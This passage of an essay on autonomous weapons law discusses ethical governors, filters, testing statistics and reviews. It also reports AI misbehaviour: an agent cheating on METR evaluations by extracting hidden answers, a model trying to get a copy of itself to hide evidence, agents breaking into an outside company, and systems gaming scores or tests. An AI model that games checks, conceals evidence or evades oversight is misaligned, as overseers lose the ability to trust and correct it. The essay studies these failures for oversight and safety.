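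Their report describes two simulator demonstrations of the governor. In one, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral inside its kill zone. The governor classed the cemetery as a cultural landmark and blocked the attack, which was probably stricter than the law requires, since soldiers at a funeral are still combatants. In the other, an enemy convoy was between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a guided bomb that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, and it allowed the attack.

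These scenarios show that the logic can work when its inputs are correct. The simulator supplied labels such as "convoy" and "hospital", and the designers named accurate target recognition as a major assumption of their research. The software under the governor's control proposed attacking every enemy it identified and made no attempt to get round the governor. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that researchers who hand in such a project get "little or no feedback" from the US defence department, so it is unclear whether anyone there plans to use it.

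The governor would have stopped the attack in the radar case. The drones' cameras correctly identified the crew as civilians, so a rule against targeting civilians would have blocked the plan regardless of its score. This is a strong argument for filters, because the case that seems most alarming, a weapon that works perfectly and targets civilians, is one of the easiest for a filter to catch.

But an optimizing planner would then look for the next best plan, and Arkin's design reports each veto back so that the system can replan. The drones might propose a second strike on the substation, timed for the crew's arrival. The target would now be a building, with the crew counted as collateral damage. If the commander had rated radar silence at level 5, the governor's table would allow the strike. The deaths would look incidental, although they would account for most of the minutes of radar silence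 the plan gains.

A filter could test for this by using the planner's model to predict how long the radars would stay silent if the crew survived, and blocking any plan whose score depends on their deaths. But somebody would have to think of that rule beforehand, just as somebody would have had to think of the repair crews. A filter that misses one unlawful plan in 1,000 will probably let at least one through if the planner offers it 1,000 of them and the misses are independent. It would be safer to have the drones stop after a veto and wait for a person.

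### Recognising civilians and weighing harm

A filter that applies the rules of war correctly can still permit unlawful attacks if the statements it receives are false. "This person is a civilian" is a legal conclusion, and a sensor can measure only proxies for it, such as clothing, behaviour or the absence of a weapon. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 people who move through a district in a day are enemy fighters, and a recognition program flags 90% of the fighters and only 1% of the civilians. It will flag 45 fighters and nine or ten civilians, so about one flagged person in six is a civilian. Arkin's design requires a measure of certainty and sets a threshold below which the robot may not fire. The threshold helps, but someone must choose it, and the law requires only that doubtful cases be treated as civilians. A camera also cannot always show whether a civilian has taken a direct part in hostilities,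 because that depends on what the person is doing and why.

Proportionality raises a different problem, because silent minutes and human lives have no common unit. Arkin's table sets a rate for weighing one against the other, but a person chose that rate and the computer only applies it. Armed forces also use set figures. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, a 2025 benchmark of how language models make military decisions, takes its threshold for acceptable civilian harm from one used in US military practice, the non-combatant casualty value. Such a figure makes the decision consistent and open to inspection, but it doesn't show that the decision is right, and a figure that suits one target may be far too high for another.

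Chapa (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and The Just War Proportionality Principle*, worries less about weighing harms than about the predictions that go into it. Commanders have always had to weigh harms they could not predict exactly. In a 1944 raid on a steelworks at Yawata, American bombers dropped 376 bombs, and one hit the target area. Chapa argues that the principle of proportionality could govern such bombing and can also govern weapons with artificial intelligence. These systems add errors that neither their developers nor their users can foresee. He therefore wants armed forces to make the systems easier to explain and to train commanders to recognise when the systems are likely to fail.

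He distinguishes between attacks that are permissible on the evidence available to the decision-maker and attacks that are permissible on the facts. Someone judging the commander's blame should look at the evidence. If an officer has good reason to expect ten civilian deaths, which the target would justify, but the attack kills 100, it was permissible on the evidence but not on the facts. In the radar case, the forecast about the crew existed only in the drones' software, and the commander never saw it. She therefore made no proportionality assessment of that attack, so any blame must be for the launch.

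### Whether a machine can follow a rule

Schieman, a philosopher at the US Military Academy, argues in *LAWS and the Law* (2024) that following the law is harder than it looks, even when the facts are clear, for three reasons. First, legal rules range from precise instructions to general duties. Second, many depend on vague words. Additional Protocol I, for example, requires forces at sea or in the air to take "reasonable precautions", and a strict reading of "reasonable" produces a very different rule from a loose one. Third, rules have to be read together. A 1907 ban on killing enemies "treacherously" has come to forbid assassination in war, which nobody could work out from the sentence alone.

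One of his examples resembles the position of a repair crew. The Geneva Conventions protect medical vehicles that display the red cross or red crescent. In some recent wars, rules of engagement have let soldiers fire on unmarked civilian vehicles that seemed to be carrying the wounded, because fighters also used such vehicles to recover weapons and intelligence from the scene. A filter that checks for an emblem would allow those attacks. A soldier might notice that an unmarked car was evacuating the wounded, which is the work the emblem exists to protect.

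Schieman has some sympathy for the view that a weapon need only comply with the law, not understand it. But he points out that a machine trained on examples of lawful conduct would learn, at best, something close to the rule against attacking civilians. It might learn not to attack them other things being equal, which is a very different rule. A penalty has the same form, because it allows the weapon to kill the crew if the gain is large enough. Schieman adds that learned systems cope poorly with situations unlike their training data, and concludes that they may suit only the narrowest tasks. This second point is probably weaker now, since the best systems handle unfamiliar problems much better than they did when he wrote. The first still applies to any rule that a system has learned only from examples.

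Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, suggest a hybrid design that combines learning from data with explicit knowledge. The ban on attacking civilians could then be an explicit rule that a high score could not override, though the weapon would still need some way to recognise a civilian.

### Vetoes for narrow classes of target

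Schieman's difficulties are most serious for a filter that has to apply the whole law correctly. A filter can avoid many of them by being stricter than the law. Suppose the drones may attack only a radar truck of a listed type, while it is transmitting, and only if no building or person other than the truck's crew is within 300 metres. This rule forbids many lawful attacks, including the one on the substation, but it contains no word like "reasonable" and leaves almost no civilian harm to weigh. Some errors remain possible, because the enemy might put a captured transmitter on a civilian truck, or the truck's crew might be trying to surrender. These errors are much rarer and easier to list than those of a weapon that may attack anything useful.

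Refusing in doubtful cases also answers an objection from mathematical logic. In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) imagine an engineer who may have hidden malicious instructions in the software that controls a railway switch. A robot must detain her if she has and release her if she hasn't. They prove that no program can choose correctly in every case, because it would have to solve the halting problem, the provably impossible task of deciding for any program whether it will ever stop. But a program can avoid ever releasing a guilty engineer if it may detain some innocent ones. Similarly, a weapon that holds its fire whenever it can't establish that an attack is lawful will miss some lawful military opportunities, but its mistakes won't kill civilians.

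Englert and colleagues concede that their cases may be rare and artificial, and they warn that a government might use their theorem to excuse an unlawful killing as "provably unavoidable". They recommend requiring makers to supply a proof that a weapon's software meets its specification, along with a tamper-resistant log of what the weapon did. Such a proof would show only that the drones obeyed their rules. If the rules did not cover second strikes, the drones could kill the crew and the proof would still be valid.

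Blycha and colleagues propose a way to put a commander's own orders into such a filter. A planner drafts the mission order in the usual format and pairs its paragraphs with fixed rules that a computer can apply, and an officer approves the whole document. In their example, a dedicated onboard chip tests each of the aircraft's manoeuvres against the rules and blocks any that break them, even when the radio link is down. The permission to act expires at limits set in the plan. The system can require separate approval from several officers for chosen types of attack. The record lists the approving officer as the person who set the plan's scope, so an investigator would at least know whom to question.

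Blycha and colleagues use a fictional search and rescue drone as their example and leave lethal weapons to a later paper. They leave judgments of distinction and proportionality to the commander and her legal officer, in effect accepting that a machine can enforce those judgments but not make them. Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023), in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, go further and outline a hypothetical targeting system that would carry out the legal tests itself. They still hold that commanders who delegate these tasks are responsible for knowing how reliable the device is and for predicting roughly how it will behave in the field.

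The commander in the radar case could not have met that standard with the drones she had. She probably could with a list limited to radar trucks, but each strike would then bring 90 minutes of radar silence instead of 2,400, and she would lose most of the advantage of a weapon that finds its own methods.

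## Experiments with learning systems in games, simulations and test flights

Before accepting such a narrow filter, the commander would want to know how likely an unrestricted system is to find an unlawful plan. Experiments can't establish that likelihood, but they show that systems told to maximize a score regularly find methods their designers would have ruled out, even in simple settings. The experiments closest to war are simulated and real dogfights, which involve no civilians, so the evidence applies to the radar case only by analogy.

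### Evolved creatures and programs

Many of the clearest examples come from digital evolution, in which a program generates candidate designs, scores them, copies the best with random changes, and repeats this over many generations. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 accounts of experiments that surprised the researchers who ran them.

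In work published in 1994, Karl Sims wanted to evolve simulated creatures that could walk. He scored each creature by its average ground speed over a life of ten simulated seconds. Evolution produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, and some added a somersault to travel further. Sims stopped this by letting each creature settle before scoring began.

Krcah wanted creatures that jump, and first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most of the winners were about 15 cm tall and jumped about 7 cm, but some were tall towers that never moved. So he changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that started out lowest. The new score ruled out the towers, but a creature could still do well without jumping. A long pole with a few heavy blocks on top toppled head first, swung its foot into the air and scored nearly ten times better than the earlier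 jumps.

GenProg, a program that evolves repairs for faulty software, scores each repair by the number of tests it passes. Researchers gave it a broken sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which counted as being in order. In another experiment, the score measured how closely a program's output matched correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and every candidate then received a perfect score.

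Like the dolphin's handlers, these designers got nothing useful. A student contest at the University of Texas at Austin in 1997 came closer to the radar case, because the unexpected method worked. The students wrote programs to play five-in-a-row on a board of unlimited size. One entry, an evolved neural network, could choose squares extremely far away. The other programs enlarged their record of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. The network won by disabling something its opponents depended on, much as the drones stopped the repairs to the grid.

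The network contained no model of its opponents' memory, and evolution kept a strange move because it happened to win. So a system can find an exploit without the drones' ability to predict what people will do, if it gets enough attempts.

The collection can't show how common exploits are, because Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for anecdotes and chose the best from 90 submissions. But they think the field's most common source of surprise is probably the gap between what experimenters meant to reward and what they did reward. They also warn that hindsight bias tends to make people who already know the explanation of an exploit overestimate how easy it was to predict. Anyone judging the commander would face the same difficulty, since the attack on the repair crew seems obvious once described.

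### Language-model agents

Designers can tell a language-model agent in words what it may not do, which they could not do with Sims's creatures. These agents use a language model, the technology behind chatbots, to carry out computer tasks step by step. METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as such an agent. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. The result is a "time horizon", which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time.

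METR defines cheating as getting a better result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any public model it had tested with the same software. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it scored the cheating attempts.

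| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not regard any of the three estimates as a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, and METR's tasks cannot reliably measure horizons anywhere near 270 hours.

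Anyone testing the drones in the radar case would face the same choice about scoring. The plan that kills the crew would get the highest score if testers counted only the minutes the radar was silent, but would score zero if they counted unlawful plans as failures. They could do this only for the unlawful plans they noticed, and readers of a report that gave just the average number of silent minutes couldn't tell whether any plans were unlawful.

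The METR result also bears on whether it would be enough to tell a weapon to obey the law. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes used strategies that its instructions ruled out. But METR believes that the wording of the task and surrounding prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so better instructions might help. One reason for caution about the evaluation is that a confidentiality agreement required OpenAI to approve METR's report before publication, though METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions.

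OpenAI also told METR about incidents during its own use of the model, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported these incidents. METR would worry more if later models seemed to misbehave much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment that shows how a system can defeat a test without any intention to deceive. Ofria was studying simulated organisms that copy themselves, and he wanted to stop their copying speed from improving. Whenever an organism mutated, he measured its speed in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Speeds rose anyway, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and the surviving organisms stopped copying themselves when they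 received those inputs.

Ofria then made the test inputs resemble the normal ones. Organisms now survived by only sometimes performing the tasks that sped up their copying. One that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could still copy itself faster afterwards. The test had unintentionally selected for organisms that looked slow during testing. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each family line in the normal environment.

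In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing an evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models.

### AlphaDogfight

In August 2020, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds military research, held the final of AlphaDogfight, a contest between computer pilots in simulated one-on-one dogfights. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), in *AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe how they ran it at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. Eight teams entered software that flew a simulated F-16 fighter. Heron Systems, a small company from Maryland, beat the much larger Lockheed Martin by 16 kills to 4 in the final. Its software then won 5–0 against a human pilot with the call sign Banger, a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course, who wore a virtual-reality headset.

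The runners-up explained the scoring. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, write that an aircraft damaged its opponent whenever the opponent was inside a narrow cone in front of its nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away. At a distance of *d* feet, the damage per second was

(3,000 − *d*) / 2,500.

The formula gives 0.2 at 2,500 feet and 0.8 at 1,000 feet, so damage built up four times as fast at the shorter distance. It has no term for the risk of a collision or the direction of the attack, so a shot at the opponent's nose earned as much as one from behind.

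Pilots usually try to get behind an opponent and stay there. According to the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative newsroom, Heron's software instead turned straight towards its opponent, fired as the two aircraft closed, and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. It recorded 213 kills and 16 deaths against the other computer pilots. Air Force and Navy training contests normally forbid pilots to face off directly or to come within 500 feet of each other. The distance limit prevents accidents, and it also matters in combat because a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the wreckage.

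The tactic was not unlawful, however. The ban is a safety rule for training and, as Sandboxx's *AI WINS FLAWLESS VICTORY AGAINST HUMAN FIGHTER PILOT IN DARPA DOGFIGHT* points out, does not apply in a real dogfight. AlphaDogfight therefore shows that a system trained on a score can adopt an effective tactic that people avoid, but not that it will commit a crime. The scoring left out much of the tactic's risk to a pilot, but unlike in the radar case, the omitted risk was mainly to the attacker's own side.

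In the software of Pope and colleagues, the reward led directly to such a tactic. The software had three specialized parts and a fourth that chose among them up to ten times a second. The designers rewarded one specialized part for getting behind the opponent, a position they defined after consulting fighter pilots. They instead rewarded the other two, the "shooters", for pointing the nose at the opponent, and the shooters learned to attack from every side, including head on. This software also beat the human pilot 5–0, partly with head-on shots.

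This probably did not surprise Lockheed Martin's team, because experts, including a former pilot, watched recordings of the specialists and the team adjusted the rewards until they were satisfied. Heron's case is less clear. The Georgia Tech Research Institute, another competitor, says on its news page that Heron's software learned the unusual manoeuvre on its own. That may be true even if Heron's engineers expected it.

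Engineers add rewards like these because a computer pilot that flies at random may never get its opponent into the cone, so the contest's own score gives it almost nothing to learn from. DeMay and colleagues warn that such extra rewards tend to encourage unintended behaviour. They instead trained their own practice opponents through tasks of increasing difficulty and matches between successive versions of the software.

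The simulation also made accurate head-on shooting easier than it would be in the air. Aviation Today (2020) reports that an Air Force weapons school graduate who co-hosted the event called Heron's aim "superhuman" but warned that the software had perfect information about both aircraft, which no pilot has in combat. With delayed or inaccurate information, a closing pass at 100 feet might be a poor tactic, and a system trained with such information might not have learned it.

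### Penalties and missing rewards in later simulations

Later researchers have tried to prevent particular unwanted tactics in advance. *An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Pursuit-Lock-Launch Missions* (2024) trains a simulated drone to chase an aircraft, lock on to it and launch a missile. One part of the reward rises as the distance to the target shrinks, so that part alone would be highest in a collision. The drone gets the final reward only if a missile hits the target, not if it brings the target down by ramming.

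*Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an especially large penalty for aircraft that leave the permitted area. The designers made it large because this may happen rarely during training, and a small penalty would then hardly affect what the system learns. An aircraft that destroys two opponents and then hits the boundary should end with a negative score.

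Neither design prevents the unwanted act. The drone can still ram its target, though it earns no final reward for doing so. In a large enough battle, the points for further kills could outweigh the boundary penalty. Ramming and boundary crossing are also easy for a simulator to detect and for a designer to list.

### The X-62A flights

DARPA and the Air Force later tested computer pilots in a real aircraft, the X-62A, an F-16 modified for research. In September 2023 it flew against an F-16 with a human pilot, in what the Air Force describes as the first dogfights of this kind. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the software had trained in "billions" of simulations and consistently beat human pilots in them. But those simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe, so some of its advantage may have come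 from manoeuvres that would have broken a real aircraft. Engineers added structural limits before the flights. The Washington Times (2024) similarly reports that the software that won the five simulated fights in 2020 had not been trained to follow the rules that keep pilots safe.

The team introduced the dogfights gradually. Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, says that the aircraft began with defensive manoeuvres, then attacked, and finally flew nose-to-nose passes within 2,000 feet of the other aircraft at 1,200 miles per hour. Heron's software sometimes passed its opponents at a twentieth of that distance. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory regards the aircraft's safety trip system as the key to testing quickly, since engineers could update the software and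 fly again within hours.

Two pilots sat in the X-62A during the flights before the dogfights, and the programme manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, said they never had to take over from the software. He also said, in I-Connect007's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight*, that live results differed somewhat from the simulations but that there were no major problems.

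This is good evidence that a learning system can work within safety limits when engineers know the dangers and can state them as numbers, such as a maximum load or a minimum distance. It is much less informative about dangers that nobody has listed, and there were too few flights to reveal rare behaviour. The Air Force has also kept the results of the dogfights secret, so outsiders can't tell how much the limits reduced performance, which would matter to a commander choosing between restricted and unrestricted drones.

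### The drone that killed its operator

A well-known story about a military drone attacking its own operator describes a test that never took place. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told it at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. In his account, a simulated drone had to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, with a human operator approving or refusing each strike. The drone earned points for destroying sites, so when the operator refused permission, it killed the operator. When the trainers took away points for killing the operator, the drone instead destroyed the communication tower that the operator used to control it.

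On 2 June the Society published a correction. Hamilton said he had misspoken and that the story was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. He said the Air Force had not tested any armed AI in this way, "real or simulated", but he still thought the outcome plausible. An Air Force spokesperson also denied that any such simulation had taken place. The PolitiFact fact-check *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation* (Tuquero, 2023) rated the claim false. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* questioned whether headquarters would know about every obscure test at Hamilton's base, but Hamilton's own correction makes a hidden test unlikely.

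The story is therefore not evidence of how real systems behave. As a thought experiment, it depends on some odd design choices. Killing the operator helps the drone only if silence counts as permission to fire. If each strike needed an explicit "yes", the drone could earn no more points after killing the operator. To learn the trick in training, the drone would also need a simulator that includes an operator and a tower it can attack, and that keeps awarding points after the operator is dead.

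The War Zone asked why the designers had only deducted points for attacking friendly forces, instead of blocking such attacks, for example with an electronic boundary. A block that protected only the operator would still leave the drone free to destroy the tower. Awarding points only for strikes that the operator had approved would be safer, because the drone would then gain nothing by cutting the link.

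### From laboratories to weapons

Most of these systems needed a huge number of attempts. A single training run for the Lockheed Martin software involved tens of thousands of simulated fights. A weapon in the field can't attack thousands of repair crews to learn which attacks lengthen the silence. It would have to learn in a simulator beforehand or predict the effects with a model, as the radar drones do.

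Either way, the simulator or the model has to include repair crews who stay at home after a colleague's death. The AlphaDogfight simulator consisted of two aircraft, the air they flew in and a minimum altitude, so training in it could not have produced a plan to attack a power station. The radar case is therefore unlikely for software trained only on a narrow task. It becomes more likely if armed forces build simulators that model how civilians behave, or put language models in weapons, since these models already contain much general knowledge about people.

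Some laboratory exploits would be useless in a real attack because they depend on a flaw in the simulator. In 1997 Feldt tried to evolve software to control the brakes that stop aircraft as they land on a carrier. Seemingly near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once, but they applied forces so large that the simulator's numbers overflowed to zero, and it recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot. The same software would wreck a real aircraft, and even a cautious first trial would probably expose the problem. The plan to kill the repair crew, however, would work in reality, so a trial that recorded only radar silence would count it as a success.

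A weapon may not behave exactly as it did in tests if it runs on a different computer, even with the same software. Pope and colleagues ran identical software with identical inputs on two kinds of graphics processor and got outputs that differed by about a millionth. The simulator applied those outputs 50 times a second, and the differences sometimes grew large enough to turn a win into a loss. The team suspected that the processors rounded numbers differently and solved the problem by cutting off the extra decimal places.

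Simulators also keep exact scores. The AlphaDogfight simulator recorded how much damage each aircraft had taken, whereas the commander has to infer from receivers whether the radars are silent and whether her aircraft are safe. A less accurate score slows learning and gives a system more ways to earn points without achieving what the commander wants.

The laboratory researchers could recover from an exploit because they could inspect the winning design, change the score and start again. Krcah's and Ofria's first corrections each led to a new exploit, but this only delayed their work. The commander's drones are out of contact for most of the week, so she might learn of the exploit only after the crew were dead.

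## What tests and legal reviews can find before a weapon is fielded

To save the repair crew, an armed force has to discover before launch, in testing or in a legal review, that the weapon would attack them. Both are fairly good at catching weapons that miss or malfunction. A plan that nobody has thought of is harder to catch, because the testers don't know what to look for.

### The Article 36 review

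Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Lawyers call this a weapons review. Each state must do its own review, so a country that buys a weapon from an ally cannot simply adopt the ally's conclusion. The article sets no procedure, and states need not publish the results. More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but only a small minority have said they run regular reviews. The United States has not joined, but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

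Lawyers usually read the duty as covering a weapon's normal or expected use. A reviewer need not foresee every misuse, since rifles are lawful even though a soldier can aim one at a civilian. The attack on the repair crew was neither misuse nor expected use, because the commander gave the drones the task they were built for and nobody expected them to carry it out that way. A rifle's reviewer can leave the choice of target to the soldier, but the drones choose their own targets, so their reviewer has to ask whether they would choose lawfully wherever a commander might send them.

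The reviewer would start with the intended use, a week over an inhabited district, mostly out of contact. Then she would read the objective, "maximize radar silence," which has no term for civilian harm. The drones may attack anything that raises the score. She can learn these facts without any testing, and they alone should worry her.

If the drones had learned their behaviour, reading the software would help her little, for the reasons Matthias gave, so she would depend on test evidence. Schraagen writes in the introduction to his edited collection, *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems* (2024), that certification authorities still need to be able to scrutinize such systems. She would want to know how often the cameras mistook one kind of vehicle for another, in what weather and against what decoys. She would also need the plans that the drones ranked highly in simulated missions,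 including those they did not carry out.

She could then approve the drones, reject them, or approve them with conditions, such as allowing attacks only on listed types of radar truck, limiting each mission to a day, and requiring a new review after any retraining. Some conditions can go into the software, and the commander receives the others as written instructions. A commander who ignores a written condition can hardly argue later that the danger was unforeseeable.

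### What a clean record shows

Suppose testers run the drones *n* times and see no unlawful attack. If the true rate of such attacks is *p* per run and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance falls to 5%, *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). When *n* is large, this is close to 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 is about −3.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the rate | Unlawful attacks expected in 1,000 engagements at that rate |
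|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95 |
| 300 | 1% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.1 |

A weapon that completes 300 test runs without an unlawful attack may have a true rate of zero, but that record, which would take a long and expensive series of live trials, is not enough to distinguish zero from one unlawful attack in every 100 engagements. If the rate were 1% or more, 300 runs without a violation would occur at most about one time in 20, so the upper bound on the rate is about 1% at 95% confidence. A single violation would raise that bound to about 1.6%.

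The runs also have to differ from one another. If the testers repeat 30 scenarios ten times each, and the drones plan the same way every time, the 300 runs give about as much evidence as 30, and the bound is close to 10%. The bound is also about 10% if all 300 runs are different but the testers notice only one violation in ten.

Even a well-run trial can set an upper limit on the rate of unlawful attacks only for conditions like those of the test. Suppose the drones kill a repair crew whenever they come across one. A crew appears in one test run in 500, but in one mission in five over the real district. There is a 55% chance that no crew appears in any of the 300 test runs. If none does, the testers would report a rate of at most 1%, while the rate in the field would be 20%.

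Changing the weapon can also make earlier test results unreliable. In the earlier search calculation, suppose one plan in 100,000 is unlawful but scores higher than any lawful plan. Drones that compare 10 plans would choose such a plan in about 0.01% of missions, and would have a 97% chance of completing 300 test missions without choosing one. If engineers then fit the computer that is 500 times as fast, the drones can compare 5,000 plans, the rate rises to about 5%, and the earlier test record no longer applies.

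### Searching for the bad plan

Random trials are a poor way to find rare behavior, so testers can search for it directly. They could use a second optimizer against the drones' planner. In each simulated situation, it would subtract the score of the best lawful plan from the score of the best unlawful one. It would then alter the situation to make the difference as large as possible, for instance by giving the enemy more spare trucks or making the mission longer. Wherever the difference is above zero, the drones would choose the unlawful plan. In the radar case, the difference is 2,040 minutes.

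If testers search for situations in which the weapon acts unlawfully, finding one is enough to show that the weapon is dangerous. Finding none shows much less, because the search may have been too weak. Testers also cannot turn the results into a failure rate, because the search deliberately picks bad situations and nobody knows how often they come up in war.

This method only requires testers to specify the harm, which is much easier than imagining the plan that causes it. They could run each simulated mission with and without the drones, and have lawyers examine every case in which more civilians died with the drones. The attack on the crew would then show up even if no tester had thought about electricity repairs.

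The unlawful behavior would show up only if the simulated district contained repair crews. So testers still need imagination to build a realistic district, and people who know how the district runs can help them.

Large-scale simulation has the same weakness. Thirty thousand simulated missions bring the upper bound down to 0.01%, but that bound applies only to the simulator. Wood (2023), in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, recalls an ordinary software fault. In February 2007, six F-22 fighters crossing the Pacific lost their navigation, their fuel systems and part of their communications at the international date line, apparently because some of their code could not handle the change of date. Testers evidently had not caught the fault, although the date line is much easier to simulate than the habits of a town.

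Wood, a philosopher who works on the ethics of war, also describes a test proposed by Andrew Hill and Gregg Thompson of the US Army War College. In their "spontaneous doctrine" test, evaluators deliberately give a robotic system the wrong equipment or organisation for its objective and let it explore other ways of fighting. Hill and Thompson meant the test as a benchmark of progress, but it would also be a good way to reveal unlawful methods. For example, drones with too few missiles to destroy the radar trucks would be likely to explore attacks on the substation and the people who repair it.

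An armed force can also field a weapon in stages. At first the drones might only propose attacks, with a person approving or refusing each one, so that an unlawful proposal can be stopped before anyone is killed. The force would give the drones more autonomy as long as their record stayed clean. This has the advantage of testing the weapon against the real enemy in the real district.

But an early stage can reveal an unlawful plan only if it shares the conditions that would lead the drones to choose that plan later. Suppose the trial missions last four hours. Destroying the substation keeps the power off for that long, so the drones never propose killing the repair crew. They would first propose it when someone extended the mission to a week, and by then they might no longer need permission.

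### The Pentagon's directive

The US Department of Defense, since renamed the Department of War, requires many of these steps in outline in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Weapons must be tested realistically against adversaries who adapt, including "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". Officials must collect data after the initial operational tests, retest the software when it changes, and watch for changes in the weapon or its surroundings that call for more testing.

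Three senior officials must also approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, with a legal review each time. The main exceptions are operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attack. The drones in the radar case would need both approvals. The department can waive the senior officials' approval when there is an urgent military need, but the waiver clause does not cover the testing rules.

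A modified weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved. Moving the drones to a district with a different grid might require new approval. Installing the faster computer probably would not, because it changes nothing on that list. The testing rules would still apply to the new computer, but their usefulness would depend largely on whether testers looked for new plans or only checked that the old safety features still worked.

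The directive is meant to minimize "failures", which it defines as a loss of intended functionality or an inability to perform as intended or designed. The attack on the crew is better read as a failure, though a narrow reading would exclude it because the drones performed exactly as designed. The definition includes unanticipated battlefield situations among the causes of failure, and the attack clearly counts as an "unintended engagement", a use of force against people whom the commander did not intend as targets. But the directive only requires officials to reduce such engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives. It assigns a senior official to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds and gives no figure itself.

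Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision of the directive added a flowchart and a working group without imposing major new limits. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* says the directive lacks specific testing protocols for AI. The directive doesn't set out detailed protocols, but it does require tests that the AI is robust and that engineers can quickly reprogram it. Quick reprogramming is of little use against behaviour that nobody sees until the drones regain contact.

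In June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) required the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. It also required standard methods for testing AI in national security. In August, the Department of War's official index, *DoW Issuances*, still listed the 2023 edition. The 90 days ended on 3 September, and no replacement appears to have become public that autumn.

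How well officials follow the existing policy is hard to judge from outside. In October 2023, the Pentagon was not discussing its senior reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey of related practice by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The auditors questioned officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, which included weapons and other tools. Six had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. The Pentagon's responsible-AI division had filled three of its 10 authorized posts. The sample was small and some projects were at an early stage, but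 the uncertainty about monitoring matters because monitoring after deployment is the part of the policy most likely to catch a plan that the tests missed.

Officials are also under pressure to move faster. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo in September 2026 on weapons for shooting down drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that lawyers should finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need, and that the services may not repeat a safety review unless a material change creates new risk. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon issued a corrected copy in November. Ten days may be enough to review an interceptor that can attack only small aircraft, but it would not be enough to search seriously through the plans of a weapon like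 the radar drones.

A separate instruction on software, which took effect the same month, ties operational evaluation to continuous delivery of new code, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* adds that a person must approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. Testing every version automatically is a sensible response to frequent change, but if a weapon gets a new version each week and each version needs 3,000 clean runs, nearly all of those runs will have to be simulated.

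### Whether conditions are enough

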